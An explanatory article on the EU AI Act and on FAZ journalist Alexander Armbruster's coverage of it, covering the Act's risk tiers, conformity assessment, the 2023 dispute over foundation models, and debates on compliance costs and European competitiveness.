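# Alexander Armbruster's coverage of the EU AI Act in the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung

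## Who is Alexander Armbruster, and what is the law he wrote about?

Alexander Armbruster is a journalist at the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung (FAZ), a German national daily. He began writing about artificial intelligence years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and he covered the subject while the European Union was making the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the law in April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024.

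Armbruster's colleagues at the FAZ also covered the Act, and the paper printed guest articles by outsiders. Only articles published under Armbruster's name, alone or with a co-author, can show his views, and whether they do depends on the kind of article. A journalist argues in his own voice in a commentary, but the opinions in a news report or an interview mostly belong to the people he quotes.

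### The 2017 series and the 2018 book

In the summer of 2017 the FAZ began a series called "Künstliche Intelligenz". Armbruster edited the book that came out of it a year later, *Künstliche Intelligenz für jedermann* ("Artificial Intelligence for Everyone", 2018). It is a book for beginners, and its subtitle translates as "How we profit from clever computers". In the preface, Armbruster and the team of authors explain that they deliberately left out the mathematics to make room for the basic ideas and the companies and researchers behind them. They also promise to pay special attention to Germany. The book has chapters on Siemens and the country's best laboratories, as well as interviews with the head of Google, Facebook's chief AI researcher Yann LeCun and the physicist Max Tegmark.

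In the preface, Armbruster and his team write that no new technology, including AI, changes everything at once. They see AI as different because machines, which have long been stronger than people, now also outperform human brains in one specialised field after another. They ask what opportunities and dangers this creates, and who earns money from it.

The opening chapter, a crash course in AI, has no byline, so it can be linked to Armbruster only as the editor who chose to put it first. Its writer calls the long-term hopes for AI enormous and at times close to a religious expectation of salvation, but thinks people often underestimate what the technology can do in the near future. As an example, the writer cites computer scientist Andrew Ng's rule of thumb that any mental task that takes a person less than a second can probably be automated, now or soon. The chapter, published four years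 before ChatGPT appeared, gives no dates for the first fully self-driving car or for a computer that can hold a discussion almost as a human would, but its writer considers it fairly certain that both will come.

In a passage that matters for the law that followed, the writer attributes the boom of those years to faster computers, huge amounts of data and a small group of experts. The example is an experiment at Google Brain, a research unit that Ng helped to build. Ng and his colleagues linked 16,000 processors and had a program work through ten million YouTube videos for several days. It learned to pick out cats, although nobody had told it what a cat was. Because such a program gets its rules from data instead of from an engineer, it can do a great deal but is hard for an inspector to check.

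The chapter is cool toward superintelligence, meaning a computer superior to the human brain in every respect. The writer quotes the physicist Stephen Hawking, who expected computers to overtake humans within a hundred years and feared that this might be the last great event in human history, but replies that for now the debate is mainly good for inventing scary films and novels. The writer draws on the computer scientist William Press, who argued that after an evening about robots taking over the world, an audience would go home more frightened but knowing about as much as before. Like Press, the book's team kept the subject small, though they gave Tegmark space to discuss it. The writer also sees no reason for anyone to feel inferior to a fast calculator, since people have coped well with cars and cranes that are faster or stronger than they are.

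That argument is more about usefulness than truth. Press's remark shows that such a debate taught people little in those years, which doesn't mean the danger is small. The writer thought it more pressing to ask which jobs would disappear, which would emerge, and who would pay when a self-driving car causes damage.

The last of these is a question for lawmakers. The book has a short chapter on the wider issue, "Braucht es Regeln für Künstliche Intelligenz?" ("Does artificial intelligence need rules?"), on pages 42 to 44. The table of contents lists no author for it, so there is no basis for attributing its answer to Armbruster.

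### The AI Act in outline

The European Commission published its draft of the AI Act on 21 April 2021. In *Die EU als Trendsetter weltweiter KI-Regulierung*, the legal scholars Ebert and Spiecker genannt Döhmann compared it to the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, describing both as attempts without parallel in the world to regulate a new technology as it develops. The German version of the draft, *Gesetz über künstliche Intelligenz* (2021), went to the Bundesrat, the chamber of Germany's state governments, in June. According to *Europäisches Gesetz über Künstliche Intelligenz* (2021), an analysis by the Freiburg think tank cep, the Commission wanted uniform rules that would both strengthen the single market and protect health, safety and fundamental rights. The Act is an EU regulation, so it applies directly in every member state.

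Like the FAZ book, the draft dealt with foreseeable uses of AI and hardly at all with superintelligence. The Act sorts those uses by the harm they can do, on four levels:

- **Unacceptable risk.** The EU bans these practices outright. One is social scoring, in which a government grades people by their behaviour.
- **High risk.** These are systems in places where errors can seriously harm people, such as a program that scans CVs and ranks job applicants. They are legal, but their makers have many duties.
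- **Limited risk.** Here the main duty is openness. People who talk to a chatbot must be able to know that it is a machine.
- **Minimal risk.** Everything else, a spam filter for instance, stays largely free of new duties.

Some summaries count three levels because they combine the last two. *Trustworthy AI*, a study of European AI policy by Hirsch-Kreinsen and Krokowski (2023), reprints one such summary by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group on AI risks.

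Most of the Act's text concerns the high-risk level. The company that makes the CV scanner, for example, must work out how the program could do harm, such as by marking down women who took time off for children, and reduce that risk for as long as the product is in use. The program's training data must be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people it will be used to assess. The company must write technical documentation that lets an authority understand the system, build in automatic logs, and give employers instructions that include the program's limits. A human must be able to oversee the program and override it. The program must also be suitably accurate and secure against attack, and the company must run a quality management system, meaning written procedures for meeting these requirements. After the sale, the company must monitor the program's performance and report serious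 incidents.

Turning the draft into law took more than three years. The Council, which represents the member states, settled its position in December 2022, a few days after ChatGPT came out, and the European Parliament followed in June 2023. The two then negotiated with the Commission in closed talks, known as a trilogue, and reached a deal in December 2023. Parliament approved the text on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, with most duties taking effect in stages afterwards. The original draft had left out general-purpose AI systems, as Hirsch-Kreinsen and Krokowski point out, and ChatGPT's success brought them into the law and set off the dispute over foundation models in 2023.

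### What Armbruster signed in 2021 and 2022

No openly readable article from 2021 under Armbruster's name deals with the Commission's draft, so his first reaction to it is unknown. The one confirmed piece from 2022 is "So stellt sich der TÜV die KI-Prüfung vor" ("How the TÜV imagines the testing of AI"), which he wrote with his colleague Carsten Knop in February. The TÜVs are Germany's technical inspection companies. They began by inspecting steam boilers in the nineteenth century, and most Germans know them from the regular roadworthiness test for cars. In early 2022 the law was still a draft, so it was an open practical question whether these companies could test software as they test cars.

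Hirsch-Kreinsen and Krokowski quote a long passage from the article in English. The speaker is an expert at a certification body, whom they do not name, and neither journalist offers an opinion in the passage. It is therefore weak evidence of Armbruster's views, but much better evidence of how an inspector thought about the task.

The expert admits that the inspectors will have to work out the details over the coming years, but already sees one clear criterion, which is whether the training data are free of bias. Statistical procedures can show whether a given group appears in the data often enough. The expert thinks an inspection should cover the system's whole development as well as what the finished system produces, from the wording of the problem through the selection, sorting and preparation of the data to the training itself, where a lot can go wrong.

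The expert then describes a pilot project in which an AI system looked for damage on turbine blades. Its camera could distinguish a hundred times more colour values than a human eye, and the system reported things the inspectors could not see. They could not immediately tell whether these were real damage or the machine's mistakes. This is the best argument in the passage for inspecting the process, because where humans cannot judge a single result, they can at least check how developers built the system. The answer is incomplete, though, since careful development makes errors less likely but does not reveal which findings are wrong.

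### Conformity assessment, step by step

The expert was describing what the Act calls conformity assessment, which checks that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements before it goes on sale. In the final law it works roughly as follows.

1. The maker establishes whether the product is an AI system at all, and whether its use is banned or high-risk. The definition covers machine-based systems that work with some autonomy and infer from their inputs how to produce outputs, such as predictions or decisions. Not everyone trusts such definitions. One AI scientist complained to Hirsch-Kreinsen and Krokowski in 2021 that lawyers were writing the rules by themselves, without knowing what an AI system is.

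2. The maker meets the duties for high-risk systems and collects the proof in the technical documentation.

3. Someone checks. For most of the sensitive uses that the Act lists, hiring and credit scoring among them, this is the maker itself, which compares its own procedures and documents with the law. An outside body steps in mainly where AI is part of a product that already needs independent testing, as many medical devices do. It can also have a role in biometric systems, which identify people by their faces or other bodily features.

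4. The maker signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product, the same mark that toys and electrical appliances carry. Most systems on the list of sensitive uses also go into an EU database.

5. If the maker later changes the system substantially, the assessment starts again.

The last step is difficult, for reasons listed in slides on AI testing from DIN, the German standards institute. Developers change AI systems quickly and often, and some systems go on learning after they are in use, so a single test soon goes out of date. Inspectors would have to monitor the systems continuously and in part recertify them. An engineer can estimate how often a steel part will fail, but according to the slides, nobody can calculate such probabilities for AI models, and experience with them is lacking too. Under the Act, changes that the maker planned and documented at the first assessment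 do not trigger a new one, but the Act cannot supply the missing failure rates.

### Who gains work from testing?

Inspection companies are among those who stand to gain from AI testing, which matters when reading the article by Armbruster and Knop. An expert from a certification body who wants to examine AI development from beginning to end is also proposing more work for certification bodies. The advice may still be right, and the turbine blades are a good reason to think so, but it comes from an interested party. Hirsch-Kreinsen and Krokowski found several signs that companies were hoping for a new business in testing and certification.

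Krokowski and Hirsch-Kreinsen (2022) report in *Vertrauenswürdige KI Made in Germany und Europe* that the accounting and consulting firm KPMG was already selling an "ethics compass" for data and AI by 2022, with advertising that alluded to the humanoid robots of the film *Blade Runner*. The German government wanted "AI made in Germany" to become a seal of quality and saw certification as a way to build trust in German products. One scientist in the same study said that clever use of such a policy gains time, because it makes entering the market expensive for outside companies.

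The Act lets makers do their own checks for most of the listed high-risk uses, including hiring programs, so the inspectors may not get much compulsory work. Medical devices, however, usually have to go to an outside body. This is a little odd, because a personnel expert whom Hirsch-Kreinsen and Krokowski cite called AI in human resources a "Wild West" with a lot of "junk software", and contrasted it with medicine, where strict controls already existed.

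That leaves a voluntary market for makers who want outside certification that the law does not require. TÜV Saarland's *Geprüfte KI-Anwendung* (2025), or "Tested AI Application", is one example. Its requirements draw on the AI Act and on ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. The first items on the list are whether the product counts as an AI system and whether the EU has banned what it does.

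## How did he cover the 2023 dispute over foundation models?

No freely available 2023 article under Armbruster's name covers ChatGPT and the Act, the duties of model makers, or the positions of Germany, France and Italy, so none offers an assessment to compare with the outcome of the dispute.

The early 2023 FAZ article "Die mächtigen neuen Assistenzsysteme" ("The powerful new assistance systems") is about ChatGPT, but Armbruster did not write it. The University of Würzburg's *The powerful new assistance systems* (2023) lists it as a guest article by the law professor Eric Hilgendorf with Alexander Pretschner, Ute Schmid and Hannah Schmid-Petri. All four were on the board of bidt, a Bavarian research institute. According to bidt's *FAZ guest article about the language AI ChatGPT*, they saw the program as a helper comparable to a spell checker or a machine translator, and asked who has to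 check what it writes. They argued that a machine cannot bear responsibility, so people who pass on its text unchecked might become liable for it.

Their question was about the people who use ChatGPT, while EU governments and the European Parliament argued in autumn 2023 about the companies that build its underlying models.

### Why the 2021 draft did not fit general models

The Commission's draft tied the duties for a system to its intended purpose. This works for a CV scanner, because its maker knows that employers will use it to rank applicants. But customers can use the same language model to rank applicants, write poems or answer complaints, and its maker may never find out. Under the draft, such a model had no risk level until somebody used it for a specific purpose.

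Hacker, Engel and Mauer (2023) observed in *Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models* that lawmakers in the EU and elsewhere had concentrated on conventional AI. The three legal scholars proposed minimum standards for every large generative model, and the full high-risk duties only for high-risk uses. They also wanted to require the companies between the model and the finished product to cooperate.

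The member states had noticed the gap before ChatGPT came out. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023), they added some duties for general-purpose AI that might end up in a high-risk system when France chaired the Council in the first half of 2022. The Czech government, which chaired the Council next, proposed applying all the high-risk duties in such cases. That would be a heavy burden for developers, because almost any general-purpose model might end up in a high-risk system, and its maker would have to prepare for hiring, lending and medicine at once.

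The Council's position of December 2022 put off the question of how to regulate generative AI. According to a July 2023 motion by the CDU/CSU, the Christian Democrats in the German parliament, the governments had agreed to keep generative AI largely out of the Act and to have the Commission first study the consequences and hold a consultation.

### What Article 28b would have required

In June 2023, Parliament adopted a position that included a new Article 28b. Taylor Wessing notes that this article brought the term "foundation model" into the legal text for the first time. Its duties applied to every foundation model, regardless of how the model was used.

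Before releasing a model, the maker would have had to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, reduce them with the help of independent experts, and record those it could not remove. It could have used only training data whose sources it had checked for suitability and bias. Throughout the model's life, it would have had to keep performance, predictability, safety and protection against attack at an appropriate level, and prove this by testing. It would also have had to limit energy use, run a quality management system, enter the model in an EU database, and give companies building on the model technical documentation and usable instructions.

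Makers of generative models such as GPT-4 also had to make sure people knew they were dealing with a machine, build in safeguards against illegal content, and publish a summary of the copyrighted material in the training data.

Article 28b's weak point was that it made no allowance for size. A university laboratory with a small language model would have had to meet much the same requirements as OpenAI.

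### Two tiers, and the break in November

Spain chaired the Council in the second half of 2023 and proposed a compromise that would put all foundation models under light duties and the most capable ones under heavier duties as well. *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* (Kohn and van Neerven, 2023) describes initial progress on this plan.

The progress ended on Friday 10 November, at a technical meeting on foundation models. France and Germany wanted the plan withdrawn. According to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023), Parliament's representatives left the room together because the Spanish chair no longer had a clear mandate to negotiate. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German Christian Democrat MEP Axel Voss, was among those who left. He told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that he would have put the law's chances that day at between zero and ten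 per cent.

Time was short, because Parliament's term ended with the elections of June 2024. The voting rules also favoured the objectors. To pass such a law, the Council needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. Germany, France and Italy together have nearly half the population, so they needed only one more state to block the Act.

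### What the three governments asked for

About a week later, the three governments put their demands in writing in *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (Italy, France and Germany, 2023), a "non-paper", as Brussels calls an informal statement of position. They supported the Act's rules for uses of AI and were willing to accept rules for general-purpose AI systems, meaning finished products that people can use for many things. But they objected to legal duties for the models inside those products. Under their proposal, the Act would cover ChatGPT but not GPT-4, the model that powers it (Fortune, 2023).

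They proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models. The codes could follow the principles the G7 countries had worked out in their Hiroshima process, and Article 69 of the draft Act, which provided for voluntary codes covering systems below the high-risk level.

The compulsory part of the governments' proposal was the model card, a kind of data sheet that many developers already produced. Every developer of a foundation model would have to publish one explaining how the model works, what it can do and where its limits lie. The governments' examples of suitable content were the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the intended use, the results of studies on bias, and red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. A European AI governance body could help write guidelines and check the cards. Companies would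 have an easy way to report a developer who broke the code, and the authority would publish suspected violations.

At first there would be no sanctions. After an observation period of unspecified length, the EU "could" set up a system of penalties if developers had repeatedly broken the transparency rules, been reported by others and still not fixed the problems. It would first have to analyse the failures and assess the likely impact. The compulsory part has a gap, because a developer who honestly documented a badly flawed model would have done most of what the card required.

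The governments rejected the two-tier plan outright, even though its stricter rules for the largest models would have applied mostly to American companies. The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation* reports that the governments worried customers would trust small European providers less if only the large providers had to follow a code.

Parliament reacted badly. "This is a declaration of war," an anonymous parliamentary official told Euractiv (2023). On 21 November Table.Media reported that Parliament had rejected the proposal and that there was no prospect of a Council majority for legal duties on foundation models.

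### Why Paris, Berlin and Rome objected

France was the first to object to the planned rules, and its reasons had much to do with Mistral, a company founded in Paris that spring, which the country hoped would become a European rival to OpenAI. The IAPP reported that French and German officials argued the rules would hurt start-ups like Mistral. The company also had unusually good access to the French government. Cédric O, who handled its lobbying, had been President Macron's minister for digital affairs until 2022, and Fortune counts him among Mistral's founders.

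Germany had an AI company to protect, Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg, which had money from SAP and Bosch. Fortune called the German government the company's "enthusiastic champion". But Germany also objected on principle. Köver reports in *Deutschland will Basis-Modelle wie ChatGPT nicht regulieren* that Volker Wissing, the minister for digital affairs and transport, wanted the EU to regulate applications of AI and not the technology itself. Wissing belonged to the FDP, a liberal, pro-business party that governed with the Social Democrats and the Greens.

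The three parties in Germany's coalition had struggled to agree. Franziska Brantner, a Green politician at the economics ministry, called the joint position important for the EU and an important step for the coalition, which suggests that the parties had not been united from the start. They disagreed again in January.

Italy's motives beyond those in the joint text are harder to identify, because it had no comparably famous company to protect. Its industry minister, Adolfo Urso, had hosted his French and German counterparts in Rome at the end of October to discuss cooperation on AI. Italy was also about to take over the G7 presidency, and the three governments wanted to model the codes on the G7's principles.

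Protecting national companies explains much of the governments' position, but it does not entirely fit with their worry about trust. If customers prefer a supplier that has to follow rules, Mistral and Aleph Alpha would gain something from being regulated. The governments could hold both views only by asking for rules that applied to everyone and cost companies very little, as the model card roughly did.

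### Regulate the use or the model?

The best argument for regulating uses rather than the technology is that harm depends on the use. A language model's invented facts are a nuisance in a birthday poem but dangerous in a summary of a patient's file. The model's maker cannot test for every use, but the company that sells the medical program knows what doctors will do with it. Rules for the technology also become outdated quickly, as the 2021 draft of the law did within two years.

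Many business associations took this side. Table.Media reported on 17 November, shortly before the three governments published their paper, that the German and French industry federations, BDI and MEDEF, had written to the negotiators to oppose the two-tier plan. DIGITALEUROPE (2023), which represents technology companies and their national associations, objected on 23 November that nobody can measure whether a foundation model is "very capable" or "high-impact". On the same day Bitkom (2023), the German digital association, asked for thoroughness before speed and noted that companies still faced legal uncertainty over the GDPR after five years. On 27 November a group of IT associations complained in BSA's *Joint Industry Statement on the EU AI Act* (2023) of unclear definitions and a departure from the principle that the Act regulates uses.

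The critics were concerned about companies that build products on other firms' models. Suppose a firm with ten employees builds a CV scanner on a language model that it rents from a large American provider. The scanner is a high-risk system, so the firm has to answer for the scanner's training data and accuracy. But it did not choose the data used to train the language model and cannot inspect them. If the scanner marks women down, the firm may be able to detect this by testing and reduce it with filters or some additional training, but it cannot repair the underlying model. Every other firm that rents the model has to find the same fault for itself.

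In theory, the firm could demand the necessary information in its contract, but researchers at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM, 2023) argued that the providers are often the stronger party and shape the contracts. They called it "myopic" to put all the burdens on downstream developers. Their proposal of 1 December followed the Spanish plan, with low-cost disclosure duties for all foundation models and further requirements for those with a high impact. Anton Leicht took the same side in *The Economic Case for Foundation Model Regulation* (2023), arguing that a strong focus on the models would benefit Europe's economy and that the fears for its model makers might be badly misguided.

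Large European companies stood in between. The ERT (2023), a round table of heads of major industrial firms, wrote to the Commission's vice-president Věra Jourová on 24 November. Like the other associations, it wanted the Act to stay neutral towards technologies. But most of its members buy AI models, and they wanted the law to oblige the makers to hand over information on training data, parameters and test results, because they could not meet their own duties without it.

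The two camps were closer on information than the talk of war suggests, since even the three governments wanted model makers to give their customers information. The camps still disagreed about whether makers should have to test their models and reduce the dangers, and whether they should be fined if they didn't.

The critics also had a point that some dangers arise without any regulated use, and the argument from uses does not answer it well. If a model helps a criminal write malicious software, no medical company or employer in between could have carried the duties, and only the maker can prevent the harm. The joint paper partly concedes this. It places the risks in the application of AI "rather than in the technology itself", but a few lines later it asks for codes to protect the models against abuse.

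### The compromise of December 2023

After the break, the Commission proposed its own compromise, and the final round of talks began on 6 December. The next day, law professor Philipp Hacker told journalists at a briefing by Science Media Center Germany (2023) that the Act was in better shape than anyone had expected two days earlier. Hacker, who had argued in the spring for light standards on models and strict ones on uses, was very pleased. Parliament and the Council announced the whole deal late on 8 December.

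The law brought back the two tiers under new names and now uses the term "general-purpose AI models". Every maker of such a model has to keep technical documentation, give the companies that build on the model the information they need, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training content. Makers who release a model under a free and open licence, and publish its parameters and the main facts about it, are exempt from the documentation duties but not from those on copyright and training content.

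The second tier covers models with systemic risk. Their makers must also evaluate the model, including by red-teaming it, assess and reduce large-scale dangers, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and intrusion. These models get no exemption for open licences.

The law presumes that a model belongs in the second tier if its training took more than 10^25 operations, that is, single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication. Engineers estimate the figure with a rule of thumb:

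operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had 175 billion parameters and learned from about 300 billion tokens, the words and pieces of words in its training text. Training it therefore took roughly 3 × 10^23 operations, a thirtieth of the threshold. GPT-4 was probably above the threshold, and outside estimates put it at about twice that level. Mistral's first model, released in September 2023, had some 7 billion parameters and would have reached the threshold only with more than 200 trillion training tokens, far more text than any developer was using. Mistral, which France had wanted to protect, was therefore far from facing the heavier duties with this model, though it might want to build a larger one.

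The threshold also partly answers DIGITALEUROPE's complaint, because a developer can count operations before anyone has used the model. But the count may not be a good measure of danger, since better methods let developers get the same abilities out of fewer operations. The Act allows for this to some extent. A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission can put a smaller model in the upper tier or change the threshold. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, still saw open questions about whether the rules would last and whether authorities could enforce them.

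The three governments lost on the tiers and on the principle that models should have no legal duties, but they won some other points. The final law separates models from systems, as they had asked, and its documentation duties cover much of what they wanted on the model card. It also keeps codes of practice as a voluntary way for makers to show that they comply. The law includes a version of the period without penalties, since the duties for model makers applied from August 2025 but the Commission could fine them only from August 2026. Unlike the governments' proposal, it fixed that date in advance.

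German business groups disagreed about the deal. On 9 December Bitkom called it a success for show, saying that it went too far on generative AI and burdened companies with regulation. A day later KI Bundesverband, the association of German AI companies, welcomed the deal in *EU AI Act* (2023) as a step towards legal certainty and one set of rules for the whole EU.

### Germany hesitates again

Two days after the announcement, Table.Media's *Political agreement on the AI Act* (2023) noted that the deal still needed the member states' approval and that it was unclear how Germany would vote. When the parties in a German coalition disagree on an EU law, the government usually abstains in the Council. An abstention has the same effect as a no because the Council counts the votes in favour.

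Wissing's ministry held out the longest but gave way at the end of January 2024, when Wissing pointed to improvements for small and medium-sized companies. France, which had also kept its reservations, agreed too. On 2 February the ambassadors of all 27 member states approved the text. According to Verfassungsblog's *Examining the EU’s Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), this ended fears that Germany, France and Italy could still block the law.

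## What did he say about regulation and competitiveness, and does the evidence support it?

Armbruster has no openly readable commentary on Europe's competitiveness in AI, and no openly readable article on the Act from the months between the December 2023 deal and its adoption. He may have written such pieces, since the FAZ reserves much of its archive for subscribers. The book he edited came out in 2018, three years before there was a draft of the Act, so it could not have covered the law.

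The FAZ also published articles on AI regulation by other people, but these are not evidence of what Armbruster thinks. Svenja Hahn, a liberal member of the European Parliament, wrote a guest article in October 2023, and an article on the paper's legal page covered fines under the Act in July 2025.

Even so, the claim that the Act would hold Europe back was common in German business circles. The argument is that rules cost money, that this cost weighs more on small firms, and that Europe therefore falls behind.

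### Two other business papers on the deal

German business papers disagreed about the final law. Handelsblatt, a business daily in Düsseldorf, wrote that it would not kill innovation. Sebastian Schmid of the Börsen-Zeitung, a financial daily in Frankfurt, expected it to strengthen Europe's competitors. He wrote in *History repeats itself with Europes AI Act* that the Americans led in technology and the Europeans led in regulation, which he called "a dubious success".

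Schmid accepted that protecting citizens from AI is a noble goal, but objected to strict rules so early. He argued that practically every American quasi-monopoly in technology grew up before there was a fixed legal framework, because users care most about efficiency and convenience. His examples were Amazon, Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Netflix. Since the Americans had only begun to talk about regulating AI, he expected American and Chinese companies to outpace European ones again. Yet he asked only that the EU go easy on reporting duties when it worked out the technical details, because compliance costs a young start-up far more than Microsoft relative to sales.

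The historical argument is weaker than it seems, because European start-ups also had few special rules to follow when Google and Amazon were small, apart from a 1995 data protection directive, and Europe still produced no Google. Something other than the law must have made much of the difference. Schmid also writes as if foreign rivals faced no comparable demands. That is true only in their home markets, since any company that sells a high-risk system in the EU has to meet the Act's requirements, wherever it is based. Still, an American company can grow large at home before it deals with European rules, which a start-up in Munich can't do.

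### What the rules cost

Estimates of the cost of compliance vary widely. In its 2021 impact assessment, the Commission gave the example of a high-risk system worth about €170,000. It estimated that the maker would pay €6,000 to €7,000 to meet the requirements and another €3,000 to €7,500 to have the system checked. Together that is 5 to 9 per cent of the system's value.

These figures leave out the quality management system, the biggest cost for a company that doesn't already have one. The consultants who prepared the figures for the Commission estimated that such a company would have to spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set up a system and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. Young software companies usually lack such a system, while makers of medical devices already have one.

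In 2021, Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation made a much more alarming estimate, that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce investment in AI by almost 20 per cent. The center belongs to a Washington think tank that takes money from large technology companies. Mueller used the same study as the Commission, and some of the researchers behind it objected to his calculation. Their highest figure, an extra cost of 17 per cent, applied only to high-risk systems, and only to companies that had none of the required procedures in place. The Commission expected between 5 and 15 per cent of AI systems to be high-risk, so applying the extra cost to the whole industry greatly overstates the total.

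All of these are forecasts made before the law existed. Its rules for high-risk AI systems have not taken effect, so nobody can yet compare the forecasts with actual costs.

### Does the cost weigh more on small firms?

The second step is the best supported. Much of the cost is fixed, since a company has to write its procedures once whether it has ten customers or ten thousand. If the ten-person maker of a CV scanner has a turnover of €1 million and pays €200,000 for a quality management system, it spends a fifth of its turnover. For a company with a turnover of €1 billion, the same bill is 0.02 per cent of turnover.

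The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, offers a comparison. Chinchih Chen, Carl Benedikt Frey and Giorgio Presidente of the University of Oxford studied what happened to companies after it took effect in May 2018, using data from 34 industries in 61 countries. They calculated how much each industry in each country sold to the EU, then compared heavily exposed companies with less exposed ones before and after the change. They chose this method over simply comparing Europe with the rest of the world because the GDPR also binds foreign companies that serve European customers.

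Among the exposed companies, profits fell by about 8 per cent and sales by about 2 per cent. The difference suggests that the companies kept most of their customers but had to spend more to serve them. Profits at small technology companies fell by almost twice the average, while large technology companies were hardly affected, which is the pattern Schmid predicted for the AI Act.

The comparison is imperfect because almost every company handles personal data, but few make high-risk AI systems, so the average effect of the AI Act should be smaller. The method can also pick up the effects of other events that hit companies selling to Europe in the same years. And the study measured profits, which are a weak indicator of whether a company invents anything.

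Lawmakers knew about the problem and gave small firms some relief. Small firms can use a simplified form for the technical documentation, and they have priority in regulatory sandboxes, where companies try out a product under an authority's supervision. Their maximum fines are also lower. For most breaches of the high-risk duties, large companies can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, while for small companies the lower of the two is the limit. The CV scanner company, with its turnover of €1 million, would therefore pay at most €30,000.

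This weakens the argument that the risk of high fines deters companies, made in *Europas digitale Innovationskraft im regulatorischen Korsett*, a paper from the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, which is close to the CDU. Some of the worry remains, because a company's owner may also be liable for the fine. The FAZ's legal page discussed this in the July 2025 article, which the law firm Covington (2025) has put on its website. The Act has no express rule on whether a parent company is liable for its subsidiary, and refers only to the "undertaking". In EU competition law, that word can include a parent that controls the subsidiary. If courts read the AI Act in the same way, a private equity fund might have to pay a fine for poor risk management at a credit-scoring company it owns. Regulation could then be causing some of the capital shortage that people list as a separate cause of Europe's weakness.

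Surveys show what founders feared from the Act, which is easier to find out than its actual effects. The Munich initiative appliedAI and several European AI associations questioned 113 AI start-ups in 2022. A third thought their systems would count as high-risk, more than twice the Commission's highest estimate. Half expected the Act to slow down innovation in Europe, and 16 per cent were considering giving up AI or moving out of the EU. The organisers represent or advise companies that the law affects. The start-ups were reacting to a draft, and saying they were considering a move did not commit them to one.

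*Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), a white paper, draws on deeper conversations with fewer people. The researchers held 15 online interviews in September and October 2025, followed by a workshop with 15 participants. They chose people from banks, hospitals, car makers, law and technology firms, and civil society groups to hear many different views. A sample like this can reveal problems but not how common they are. The researchers also recorded positive themes, including a standard that people can trust and one set of EU rules in place of national ones.

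In November 2025 the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a large German foundation, published *Simplifying European AI Regulation*, a study that covers much more than the number of duties. It discusses who is responsible when a company fine-tunes another firm's model, meaning that it trains the model further for its own purposes, and how companies along the supply chain should cooperate. It also examines the complexity, accessibility and timing of the technical standards. These are mostly problems of uncertainty. In Schmid's commentary, the lawyer Marieke Merkle warned about unclear rules combined with high fines, which lead cautious companies to do more than the law requires.

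### Did the rules put Europe behind?

The third step does not fit the timeline, because the AI Act cannot have caused problems that were reported before it existed. In December 2020, four months before the Commission proposed the Act, François Candelon of the Boston Consulting Group published a commentary in Fortune titled *Europe is missing out on the A.I. revolution*, though he thought there was still time to catch up. Bruegel's *Europe has an artificial-intelligence skills shortage* (2020) reported that German firms in 2019 needed six months on average to fill a technical position.

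So the AI Act did not start the lag, but other European regulation could have, since the GDPR was by then more than two years old. The Act could also still have done harm later, because investors look ahead. A fund deciding in 2022 whether to back a maker of hiring software would have read the draft.

Product delays are mostly poor evidence against the AI Act, though people often cite them. Google launched its chatbot Bard in the EU in July 2023, months after the US launch, following questions from the Irish data protection authority. In June 2024, Meta postponed its AI assistant in Europe after the same authority intervened, and Apple held back its new AI features, citing the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law for the largest platforms. All of this happened before the AI Act entered into force. *The EU AI Act*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the general point that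 people blame the Act for delays caused by other laws, naming the GDPR and the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms. A product manager waiting for permission may not care which law is responsible, but weakening the AI Act would not have brought Bard to Europe any sooner.

Large gaps in investment and computing power support the other explanations for Europe's position. Stanford's AI Index puts private investment in American AI companies in 2023 at about $67 billion, against about $11 billion for the EU and the United Kingdom together. The economist Monika Schnitzer told the FAZ (2026) that Europe has 5 per cent of the world's computing capacity but 20 per cent of its economic output. Philippe Aghion, who won the Nobel prize for his work on how innovation drives growth, calls in DW's *AI* (2026) for better research funding and more venture capital.

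According to Gulf Times' *What Europe's AI strategy should look like*, fewer than 12 per cent of small enterprises in the EU used even one AI tool, compared with around 40 per cent of larger ones. These figures predate the current generation of AI agents. But most small firms that don't use AI are not trying to sell a high-risk system, and the Act requires little of a bakery that uses a chatbot to draft its letters. Adoption was also low in the US, which had no AI Act. In a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York that the article cites, only 25 per cent of service firms and 16 per cent of manufacturers in the region used AI.

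These causes affect which remedy makes sense. If Europe is too far behind to build the best models, as the Gulf Times article argues, it may gain more by using models made elsewhere. Bruegel's *Europe’s artificial intelligence strategy should be built on European strengths* (2026) recommends this, together with sound regulation. But Europe would then depend on the countries that make the models, which the EU's current plans for data centres and European models are meant to prevent.

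### The case for common rules

Defenders of the Act say that it does little damage, and they also think common rules help business. *Regulate or stagnate* (2025), published by the think tank European Council on Foreign Relations, argues that the real problem is the lack of common rules and that Europe should set the standard. It appeared after the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, where the US refused to support even a mild final statement. In the US, almost 40 states regulate AI in their own ways, according to the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. Under the Act, the maker of the CV scanner can at least prepare one set of documents for 27 countries.

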